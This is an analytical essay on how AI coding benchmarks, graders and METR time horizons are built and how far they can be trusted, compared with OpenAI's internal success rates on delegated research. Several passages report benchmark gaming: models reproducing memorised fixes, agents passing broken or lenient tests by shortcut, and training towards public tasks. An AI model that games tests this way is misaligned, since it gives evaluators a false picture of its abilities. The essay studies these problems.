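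To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of some fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave one fix with its line numbers when given only the task's ID. In its own runs, Epoch AI blocks internet access and deletes the code's later history. This keeps an agent from looking up the answer but can't remove what the model has memorized.

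OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark after concluding that gains increasingly reflected exposure to it in training. OpenAI had a commercial reason to drop it, since Anthropic's models had led the benchmark for most of its history. But the case against the benchmark rests on published examples that anyone can check, including some from OpenAI's own models.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks, as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. From these results, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. This time the reviewers also looked for tests that check too little.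 The engineers chose that as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents for only 4.1%.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, an agent that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70%, so the leading agent must have passed at least about a third of the broken tasks. Either the tests were too lenient, or the model guessed or remembered what they required. Near the top of such a benchmark, a few extra points may have little to do with better programming.

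### Writing maintainers' standards into the grader

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has tried to build an automatic grader that applies a maintainer's standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 maintainers wrote for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The instructions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, so the agent has to work out the rest from the code, as a human contributor would.

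FrontierCode grades with a rubric of weighted criteria. Some criteria are blockers, such as not breaking existing features, and a change that fails any of them scores zero because the maintainer would refuse it. Otherwise the grader takes a weighted average, as in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, but counts each criterion as either met or not met. For example, if the weights add up to 10, a change that fails only a readability criterion with a weight of 1 scores 0.9.

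Ordinary tests cover part of the rubric. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the old, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there can't detect the bug. The grader also checks that the agent changed only the necessary files. A language model adapts the reference tests to the agent's code before they run, so that a good solution isn't rejected over the name of a function. Another model judges the code's quality against written criteria.

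In one task, the agent has to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. Anyone running the program would see the same message, so a test of its behaviour would pass. The rubric classes this as a blocker because the lines could end up in different places if someone later changed where the function sends its output. This standard is reasonable for a project that people will maintain for years, but someone who needs a script for one afternoon might not care.

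Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) replaced the benchmark in October with a version that has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. The new version also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the instructions report a bug in one place and the same bug exists in parallel code, the agent should fix both. Every model that Cognition compared on the two versions scored lower on the new one.

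| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

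An agent that clears the blockers on half of the tasks and averages 90% on those would score 45%, so a score of 45.5% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the changes. The scores also come from each model's best setting for how long it reasons, which may not be the setting a customer pays for.

Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because it trains its own models. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) write in *SWE-1.7* that the company applies its principles of good software engineering both in FrontierCode and in training. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) then advertised that model's score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1. Cognition also published the version 2.0 results, although SWE-2 fell from third to sixth of the eight models. SWE-2 still led Kimi K3, the model Cognition built it from, by about six points, which suggests that its training hadn't merely fitted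 it to the older tasks.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the benchmark "Not enough info" and takes its scores from Cognition. Lu and colleagues report that errors are 81% less common than on other benchmarks, but they describe these as wrong passes in one place and as all grading errors in another. They also say that maintainers would approve any change that meets the rubric, but they don't report testing this with a blinded review like METR's. FrontierCode probably comes closer to a maintainer's judgment than tests alone do, but we don't know how close.

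### Do grading errors multiply?

Benchmarks outside coding have these flaws too. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (Zhu et al., 2025) examined ten popular agent benchmarks. According to the summary in *Measurement Without Validity*, seven had flaws in their tasks and seven had flaws in how they judged the outcome. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline-booking tasks. This can happen when the agent should refuse a request and the grader checks only the booking records, which stay the same whether the agent refuses or does nothing. In other cases, language models acting as judges made arithmetic mistakes.

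Benchmark builders could detect many such errors by comparing the grader's verdicts with those of people. The percentage of verdicts that match isn't enough. If an agent fails 90% of its tasks, a grader that marks 90% of results as failures at random will agree with a perfect judge 82% of the time. Statisticians therefore use measures such as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

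$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

Kappa measures agreement between graders, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a preprint by Gurram in which two people agreed with a kappa of 0.835, while a program that looked for expected pieces of text agreed with them at only 0.049. A single language model reached 0.567 and a panel of three reached 0.432, so adding judges doesn't necessarily help. *Measurement Without Validity* also surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no measure of this kind. Its papers were chosen to illustrate different problems, so the proportion may not hold across the field.

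The paper's main argument is that errors at different stages of a benchmark multiply:

$$V_{\text{total}} \leq V_1 \times V_2 \times V_3$$

V₁ is how well the tasks represent the ability in question, V₂ is how closely results with simulated users match results with real ones, and V₃ is how well the grader agrees with an independent standard. Each runs from 0 to 1. If the three stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, then at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 42% is left. The paper presents this calculation as an unproven rule of thumb, and it assumes that the failures at each stage are independent.

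Suppose the three numbers are the shares of tasks that each stage handles properly. Then 42% of tasks come through all three stages intact if the flaws are independent, 70% if they all fall on the same tasks, and 25% if they never coincide, so 42% isn't always the maximum. Some overlap is likely, because a vaguely worded task is also harder to grade, and the engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro often found several faults in one task. But the paper notes that when models from one company write the tasks, play the users and grade the results, they may share the same biases, which would make the separate estimates too high.

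Errors can also cancel out. If 50 of 100 results are good, and a grader fails ten of the good ones and passes ten of the bad ones, the score is still 50%. The overall score is right, but a fifth of the verdicts are wrong, which matters a lot to someone who relies on individual verdicts. The paper cites results in which simulated customers made agents look worse than real customers did on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Multiplying three losses together can't represent errors that offset each other, because every error in that formula makes the benchmark worse.

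The formula is also hard to apply. The three quantities are different kinds of statistic, so it isn't clear what their product measures, and the paper found no value of V₃ for any of the five benchmark set-ups it examined. For SWE-bench Verified, a rough estimate from METR's figures is a kappa of about 0.3, assuming that tests pass 58% of changes and maintainers accept 23%, nearly all of which also passed the tests. Even an excellent grader would score below 1 on this comparison, because the maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had merged.

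## How a time horizon is calculated and how precise it is

An agent's pass rate depends on how hard the tasks are, even when the grading is perfect. METR instead reports results in units of time, which people already understand. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

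The calculation starts with tasks of very different lengths. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Of the 228 tasks, 157 come from HCAST and are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Another 66 are very short software tasks, and five are machine-learning research problems from the RE-Bench benchmark.

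METR then works out how long each task takes a human. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), and the ordinary average is 2.5. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid human time, for example because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate.

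Each agent attempts each task about six to eight times. METR's staff look for runs that passed by a shortcut and correct their scores. METR then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, p, to the task's human time, t:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b \times (\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 when p is 50% and about 1.39 when p is 80%. On the right, h is the 50% horizon, and b is how much the log-odds fall each time the human time doubles. For each agent, METR finds the h and b that best match the agent's passes and failures. METR gives tasks in large families less weight, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

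Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 5 hours and b is 0.6. To reach 80%, the log-odds must rise from 0 to 1.39, which takes 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 halvings of the task's length. Halving 5 hours 2.3 times gives about 1 hour, the agent's 80% horizon. The formula for any success rate is:

$$t_p = h \times 2^{-\frac{1}{b}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

At 99% it gives about a minute and a half.

The shape of the curve is an assumption, and others are plausible. One alternative is a constant failure rate, in which the agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of human work. An agent with a 5-hour horizon would then have to get through two 5-hour stretches to finish a 10-hour task, with a 50% chance each time, so it would succeed 25% of the time. Success halves with each further horizon length:

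$$p = 0.5^{\,t/h}$$

This model puts the 80% horizon at about 97 minutes and the 99% horizon at about 4 minutes.

| Human time of the task | Success under METR's curve (b = 0.6) | Success with a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 95% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 87% |
| 5 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 35% | 25% |
| 20 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 40 hours | 14% | 0.4% |

The constant failure rate is a special case of the Weibull curve, a survival model that also allows the risk of failure to rise or fall over time. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry tried the Weibull curve and several others on METR's data. The Weibull curve predicted results on unseen task families about as well as METR's own curve. The data therefore don't establish that METR's curve has the right shape, and the shape matters a lot for anyone who needs a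 success rate far from 50%.

Nobody has measured a 99% horizon, and the figures of a minute and a half and 4 minutes come from extending two curves. Thomas Kwa, the first author of the original time-horizon paper, explains why in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026). Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, and almost all of them would have to be free of faults. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a flawless agent would succeed on only 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

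### What a five-hour horizon means in practice

A 5-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a person would write and revise.

A model with a 5-hour horizon may also pass some 5-hour tasks every time and fail others every time. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models and found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were either all passes or all failures. A standard fit would predict about 60% if the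 runs were independent. Someone whose agent fails a task can't count on success after a few more attempts, because the task may be one that it always fails.

The human hours in a time horizon are those of a capable newcomer. METR compares the professionals it timed to a new hire or freelance contractor, who has to learn how a project works before changing it. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If that ratio applied generally, a 5-hour horizon would correspond to work that takes an experienced maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour. The ratio is only a rough guide because it comes from a handful of problems in one organisation's code. Still, a manager who estimates a job by how long the regular staff need could easily overrate the agent.

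Kwa also warns against treating the horizon as the length of job people can safely delegate. Some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the work agents take over, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to resolve. To convert horizons into time saved, researchers would have to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking results and doing parts of the work themselves.

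METR doesn't count a job as a long task if it is made up of many separate short ones. It treats 1,000 one-hour math problems as one-hour tasks, not as one 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do them in parallel. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

### Horizons for other kinds of work

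METR's published horizons describe software work. Kwa reports that when METR's researchers applied the same method to other kinds of work, horizons were fairly similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use, where agents operate programs by looking at the screen. An agent with a 5-hour horizon on software would then have a horizon of 3 to 7.5 minutes on visual computer use. Kwa attributes this partly to poor perception. Horizons can also be very short for physical work. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes.

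The method fails for some work because it assumes that longer tasks are harder for the agent. In SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price should be a decent indication of how long an engineer needs, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate. Kwa still doesn't know why. Price may be a worse guide to time than it seems, or length may matter less for these jobs. If success really doesn't fall with length, b is close to zero and the curve is almost flat, so a few extra passes or failures can move the 50% point enormously.

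Besides SWE-Lancer, Nguyen and Fithian point to METR's finding of a weak relationship between human time and agent success on video-understanding tasks, and to work by Mertens and colleagues that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In the Center for AI Safety's results on the Remote Labor Index, success didn't fall as human time rose. For much of the work people might give to an agent, then, how long a task takes a person may not be a good predictor of whether the agent can do it.

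The method does work on a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, where *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) finds time horizons useful for ranking models. The paper recommends reading these horizons as summaries of one benchmark, because they depend on the choice of human baseline, the family of tasks and the mix of attempts available for each model. It also cautions that the fitted curve doesn't describe how a model's reasoning deteriorates on harder problems.

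### The uncertainty in a single horizon

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It calculates such intervals by bootstrapping. It draws task families at random from the suite, allowing repeats, does the same for the tasks within each family and the runs of each task, then recalculates the horizon from the new sample. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Kwa stresses that METR means these error bars literally, and that it has no idea whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

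The intervals widened as agents improved, because few tasks were hard enough to tell the best agents apart. shash42 (2025), in *how to game the metr plot*, pointed out that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range that contained the horizons of the leading models of 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could train for them, perhaps without intending to. Claude Opus 4.6 soon exceeded that range. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had 19 tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. METR warned, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos in May 2026, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

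Estimates of the difference between two models are a little more precise than these intervals suggest, because models tend to do well or badly on the same tasks. Even so, Kwa thinks it matters little whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

The bootstrap accounts for chance in which tasks METR included, but not for the choices METR made in the analysis, so Barry changed several of those choices to test their effect.

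| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons of recent models | Effect on 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Use a different curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Leave out the public tasks | Usually within 5–10%; 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 | Lower for most recent models |
| Cap human times at 8 hours | 10–15% lower | Small |
| Correct for errors in human times | Perhaps 30% lower (0–60% is possible) | Perhaps 20% higher (0–50% is possible) |

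Most of these changes leave a model's estimate inside its published interval, and Barry thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any of them. For example, the 40% fall for Claude Opus 4.6, from about 12 hours to about 7, came almost entirely from RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one task that Claude Opus 4.5 had never completed. The improvement may be genuine, because Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and the newer model is also good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere.

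Better results on easy tasks can also lower a model's 50% horizon. Barry took Claude Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task under 15 minutes to a success. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR's curve has a single slope, so occasional failures on very easy tasks make the whole curve shallower and stretch it towards longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve could be steeper. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, as one would expect from better results.

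Errors in the human times are harder to correct. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than recorded, because a task is more likely to be among them if its recorded time is too high. That would inflate the horizons of the best agents.

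METR's treatment of failed human attempts has the opposite effect, lowering the time horizons. If someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than six hours, but METR discards that attempt. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included the failures and found horizons 28% to 47% higher. Kwa says METR left them out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. The two corrections are similar in size and could largely cancel each other out.

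Jonas Moss argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and Moss argues that METR's method describes only a task of typical difficulty for its length. GPT-5's split between tasks it always passed and tasks it always failed shows that this variation is real. But a tenfold error is hard to reconcile with Barry's results. One of Barry's methods averages the observed success rates of tasks of similar length, so it includes the hard ones without assuming anything about typical difficulty. The 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 varied by only about a factor of two across all the methods Barry considered reasonable.

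### Why the trend is steadier than the level

ErnestScribbler mainly examined how errors in the human times affect METR's trend line. Accounting for uncertainty in those times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 5-hour horizon could really be 2.2 hours or 11.5 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

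If METR's professionals were all 2.3 times slower than METR assumed, every task length and every horizon would be too long by the same factor, but the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's would stay the same. An error that grows with task length is more serious because it would distort the growth trend. If METR's fastest people did the hardest tasks, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for short tasks, and the true growth would be faster than the plot shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR. Kwa reports a related concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have no timed attempts, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

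An error in the level of the time horizon matters less to a forecaster than to a user. If horizons double every seven months, an error by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, shifts the date at which agents reach a given horizon by about eight months. But a user who has a 5-hour task today needs to know whether the agent's horizon is nearer 2 hours or 12, and can't learn that from the stability of the trend.

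Nguyen and Fithian tested a different assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a spline, a smooth curve whose shape comes from the data:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b \times f(\log_2 t)$$

Here a is the AI's ability, and f converts a task's human time into its difficulty for AI. The curve of f was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes 2 minutes. A rise in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore represents much less progress than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's plot.

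To check that the new curve wasn't fitting noise, the researchers estimated it on four fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. Its predictions were better than the straight-line method's on all 12 measures, although for most individual models the difference was too small to be conclusive. The improvement was greatest for models of GPT-4's generation, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. The old and new curves are almost the same for the strongest models, so the finding changes estimates of past AI progress more than estimates for the agents people use now.

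Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's horizons with the ability scores from their own model, which aren't converted into minutes. After rescaling, the two sets were almost identical (R² = 0.996). METR's plot seems to track AI's general ability on these software tasks very well, even where the values in minutes are doubtful. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the straight line will continue for tasks longer than those METR had. Difficulty could flatten out again or rise sharply, and a straight-line fit wouldn't reveal it.

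### The November 2026 update

On November 20, 2026, METR published a new version of its time horizon plot with a larger range of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the plot as evidence on how far public models could speed up AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new suite includes tasks that are more open-ended than the original ones and tasks that would take people far longer. It also reports that METR tested models on work that requires judgment.

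The leading models can now finish software tasks that take a person about a work week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, lists GPT-6 Astra among these models and gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The work-week figure is rounded, and the true value could be well above or below it. If its interval were proportionally as wide as Claude Opus 4.6's, it would run from about 18 to 220 hours, though the longer tasks in the new suite should narrow it.

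The doubling time is much shorter than the seven months that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to early 2025, but the change wasn't sudden. Horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after their paper, which is a doubling every three and a half months. Over a year, horizons grow about 3.3-fold at the older pace and tenfold at the newer one.

As horizons reach weeks, it also becomes less clear what they measure. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that a one-hour debugging task can hardly ever be divided among several people, because each step depends on the one before, whereas a project of many months can and usually should be. On this view, few tasks are inherently a year long, and agents that consistently manage 80-hour tasks might be able to complete far larger projects, with some agents planning and others carrying out the pieces. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because splitting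 a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole could itself take two months. Cunningham has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, since adding people shortens a job only as far as its steps can be done in parallel.

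## How time horizons compare with success on delegated research work

METR chose, timed and graded the tasks behind its time horizons. AI companies can compare those horizons with how agents do on work that somebody wanted done, because their own researchers routinely delegate tasks to agents and the companies keep the records. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures from such work. In these figures, agents fail on much shorter tasks than their time horizons would suggest, although OpenAI's task hours may not be comparable to METR's.

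### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers everyone in the company's research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. By mid-August, agents there were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labour.

OpenAI used an AI system it calls an agentic classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have taken. The success rates cover only tasks for which OpenAI could find out what happened, and the charts leave out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

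Leaving out the uncertain cases could change the success rate a lot. Suppose researchers delegate 150 tasks, OpenAI can settle the outcome of 100, and 46 of those succeeded. The reported rate would be 46%, but the true rate for all 150 could be from 31% to 64%. A bug fix is also easier to verify than advice about which idea to pursue, so the sample probably leans towards the kind of work that benchmarks already cover.

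Between January and July, success rates generally rose for tasks of several lengths. But over the six months before the report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

OpenAI published a follow-up in November with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the follow-up's estimates of how often agents succeeded without human intervention.

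| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the type of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. If the inference tasks were longer, that could explain part of the difference.

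In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) restates the second figure as a 75% failure rate on inference coding tasks. This overstates failure, because the 75% includes every task that an agent finished after a person stepped in. If more than half of the successes in the four-to-eight-hour group still needed help in October, agents finished over 70% of those tasks in total. The real total is probably lower, since unassisted success had risen so quickly, but agents clearly finished many of the "failed" tasks with help.

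In September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent that fails most day-long tasks when working alone can still meet that definition if someone corrects it along the way.

OpenAI's researchers evidently find such agents useful. EconoTimes describes a hypothetical survey question in which the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its headcount to keep them. Respondents didn't have to live with the loss, so these percentages may be too high. There is also some evidence from behaviour. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them.

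### From success rates to a horizon

Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's success rates gives approximate time horizons. The calculation below treats every task in a group as having the group's middle length (2.8 or 5.7 hours, using geometric means) and finds the curve that passes through both success rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
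| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon rises 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon barely moves, because success rose relatively more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. The 80% figures are much less certain because they are far shorter than the tasks used to estimate them. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and at 37% it would be 9 minutes. The 50% horizon would hardly change in either case.

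In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares internal horizons like these with forecasts based on benchmarks. He concludes that the forecasts greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research, and that the error is growing. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates for matching models are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

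The time horizons in this comparison are estimates, not METR measurements. Each estimate converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, into the horizon METR might have found. Small errors in the score can become large errors in the horizon, because horizons have grown exponentially and a few ECI points can correspond to a doubling.

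Naam also gives much larger ratios of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. These ratios use an ECI-based estimate of 26.7 hours for the 80% horizon of the most capable models as of September 1, so they don't show that the gap for any particular model has quadrupled. That estimate is also well beyond the range that METR could measure reliably with its older tasks.

Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes implied by the two success rates that EconoTimes reports, so Naam doesn't appear to have misread OpenAI's data. If the ratio of 33 uses the same 12 minutes, the benchmark estimate behind it is 6.6 hours.

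METR's direct measurements also point to a large gap. In its November update, METR put the time horizon of the leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about a work week. If that is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it is 18 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's October figures. The true ratio for GPT-6 Astra could be smaller, because OpenAI's researchers may have been using weaker models for some of their tasks. But this comparison needs no conversion from ECI, so problems with that index can't explain the gap.

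Google's own conclusions are compatible with a short internal horizon. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on the model of that name, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but finds that some parts of the work are becoming automated, with people still involved.

### What else could explain the gap

METR's and OpenAI's hours may assume people with different levels of familiarity with the code. METR's are for capable newcomers, while OpenAI's estimates are for "a human". If that human is an OpenAI researcher who already knows the code, and newcomers need 5 to 18 times as long, as they did on METR's own code, then work that takes the researcher 12 minutes could take a newcomer 1 to 3.6 hours. The ratio of 33 would then fall to about 2 to 7.

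This may be the largest correction, but it is also very uncertain. For a manager who measures tasks by the hours an experienced team would need, the short internal horizons are still a better guide than the benchmark figure.

Some delegated tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to make an experiment work when the idea behind it is wrong. METR tries to keep impossible tasks out of its benchmark, whereas nobody removes them from a researcher's day. Naam lists this among the criticisms of the comparison. Its effect is easy to estimate if the same share of tasks is impossible at every length and OpenAI counts them all as failures:

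$$\text{success on possible tasks} = \frac{\text{observed success}}{1 - \text{share impossible}}$$

If 10% of the tasks were impossible, October's success rates on the rest would be 51% and 39%, and the 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 26. If 20% were impossible, the horizon would rise to 44 minutes, which is less than a threefold change, so impossible tasks alone can't account for a ratio of 33. Impossible tasks and the difference between newcomers and experienced staff could together account for most of it.

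A consistent error in the estimated human times is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because tasks that OpenAI puts at 12 minutes would really have to take 6.6 hours. Random errors are more plausible, and they also shorten the 80% horizon. If some tasks labelled as 10 minutes really take three hours, agents will fail many of them, which lowers the success rate on tasks labelled as short. Other tasks labelled as long are really short, which raises the success rate on tasks labelled as long. The curve of success rate against task length becomes flatter and reaches 80% only at very short lengths, even though the agent is no worse.

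This makes the 50% horizon safer to compare, and the gap is smaller there. But the 50% horizon isn't enough for someone who needs an agent to be right at least 80% of the time. They would need to know how much of the flatness comes from bad time estimates and how much from agents failing simple tasks.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so its figures don't isolate improvements in the agents. Suppose that in March 80% of the two-to-four-hour tasks were routine, and agents succeeded on 25% of the routine tasks and 15% of the hard ones, or 23% overall. Suppose that by October only half the tasks were routine, and agents succeeded on 62% of those and 30% of the hard ones, or 46% overall. With March's mix of tasks, October's rate would have been 56%. In this invented case, the published figures understate the agents' improvement by about 10 percentage points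 because people responded to it by assigning a larger share of hard tasks.

The change in the mix of tasks could also have raised agents' success rates. OpenAI's September report says that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, but also notes marked growth in technical help and in monitoring runs, and agents do best at monitoring. People also learn which tasks are worth delegating. Without success rates for a fixed mix of tasks, there is weaker support for Naam's claim that the gap is widening than for the claim that it exists. The difficulty of delegated tasks doesn't excuse the gap itself, because if real two-hour tasks are harder than two-hour benchmark tasks, that is one reason the benchmark overestimates success.

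Naam mentions another criticism, that the internal data come from two companies and a third, Anthropic, may be far ahead of them. This could matter for the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the two companies' figures with the best models of the day, but it can't explain a gap between OpenAI's agents and benchmark estimates for OpenAI's own models.

Anthropic has published much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main result is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.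 That result is about the speed of progress, which an agent could double by making experiments much faster to run while still failing most day-long tasks when nobody helps. It therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the short horizons at OpenAI and Google.

### Research that is hard to check

OpenAI's figures provide little evidence about the most open-ended part of research, because researchers delegate little of it. By August, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text agents produced at OpenAI, and people still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

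METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents finishing software projects that would take experts days or weeks. These were projects where progress was easy to verify, such as rebuilding existing software, finding security flaws or making code faster. The agents were significantly weaker when they needed strategic judgment or had to anticipate an adversary.

In November, METR tested judgment more directly. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Press accounts disagree on whether any of the designs was useful. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

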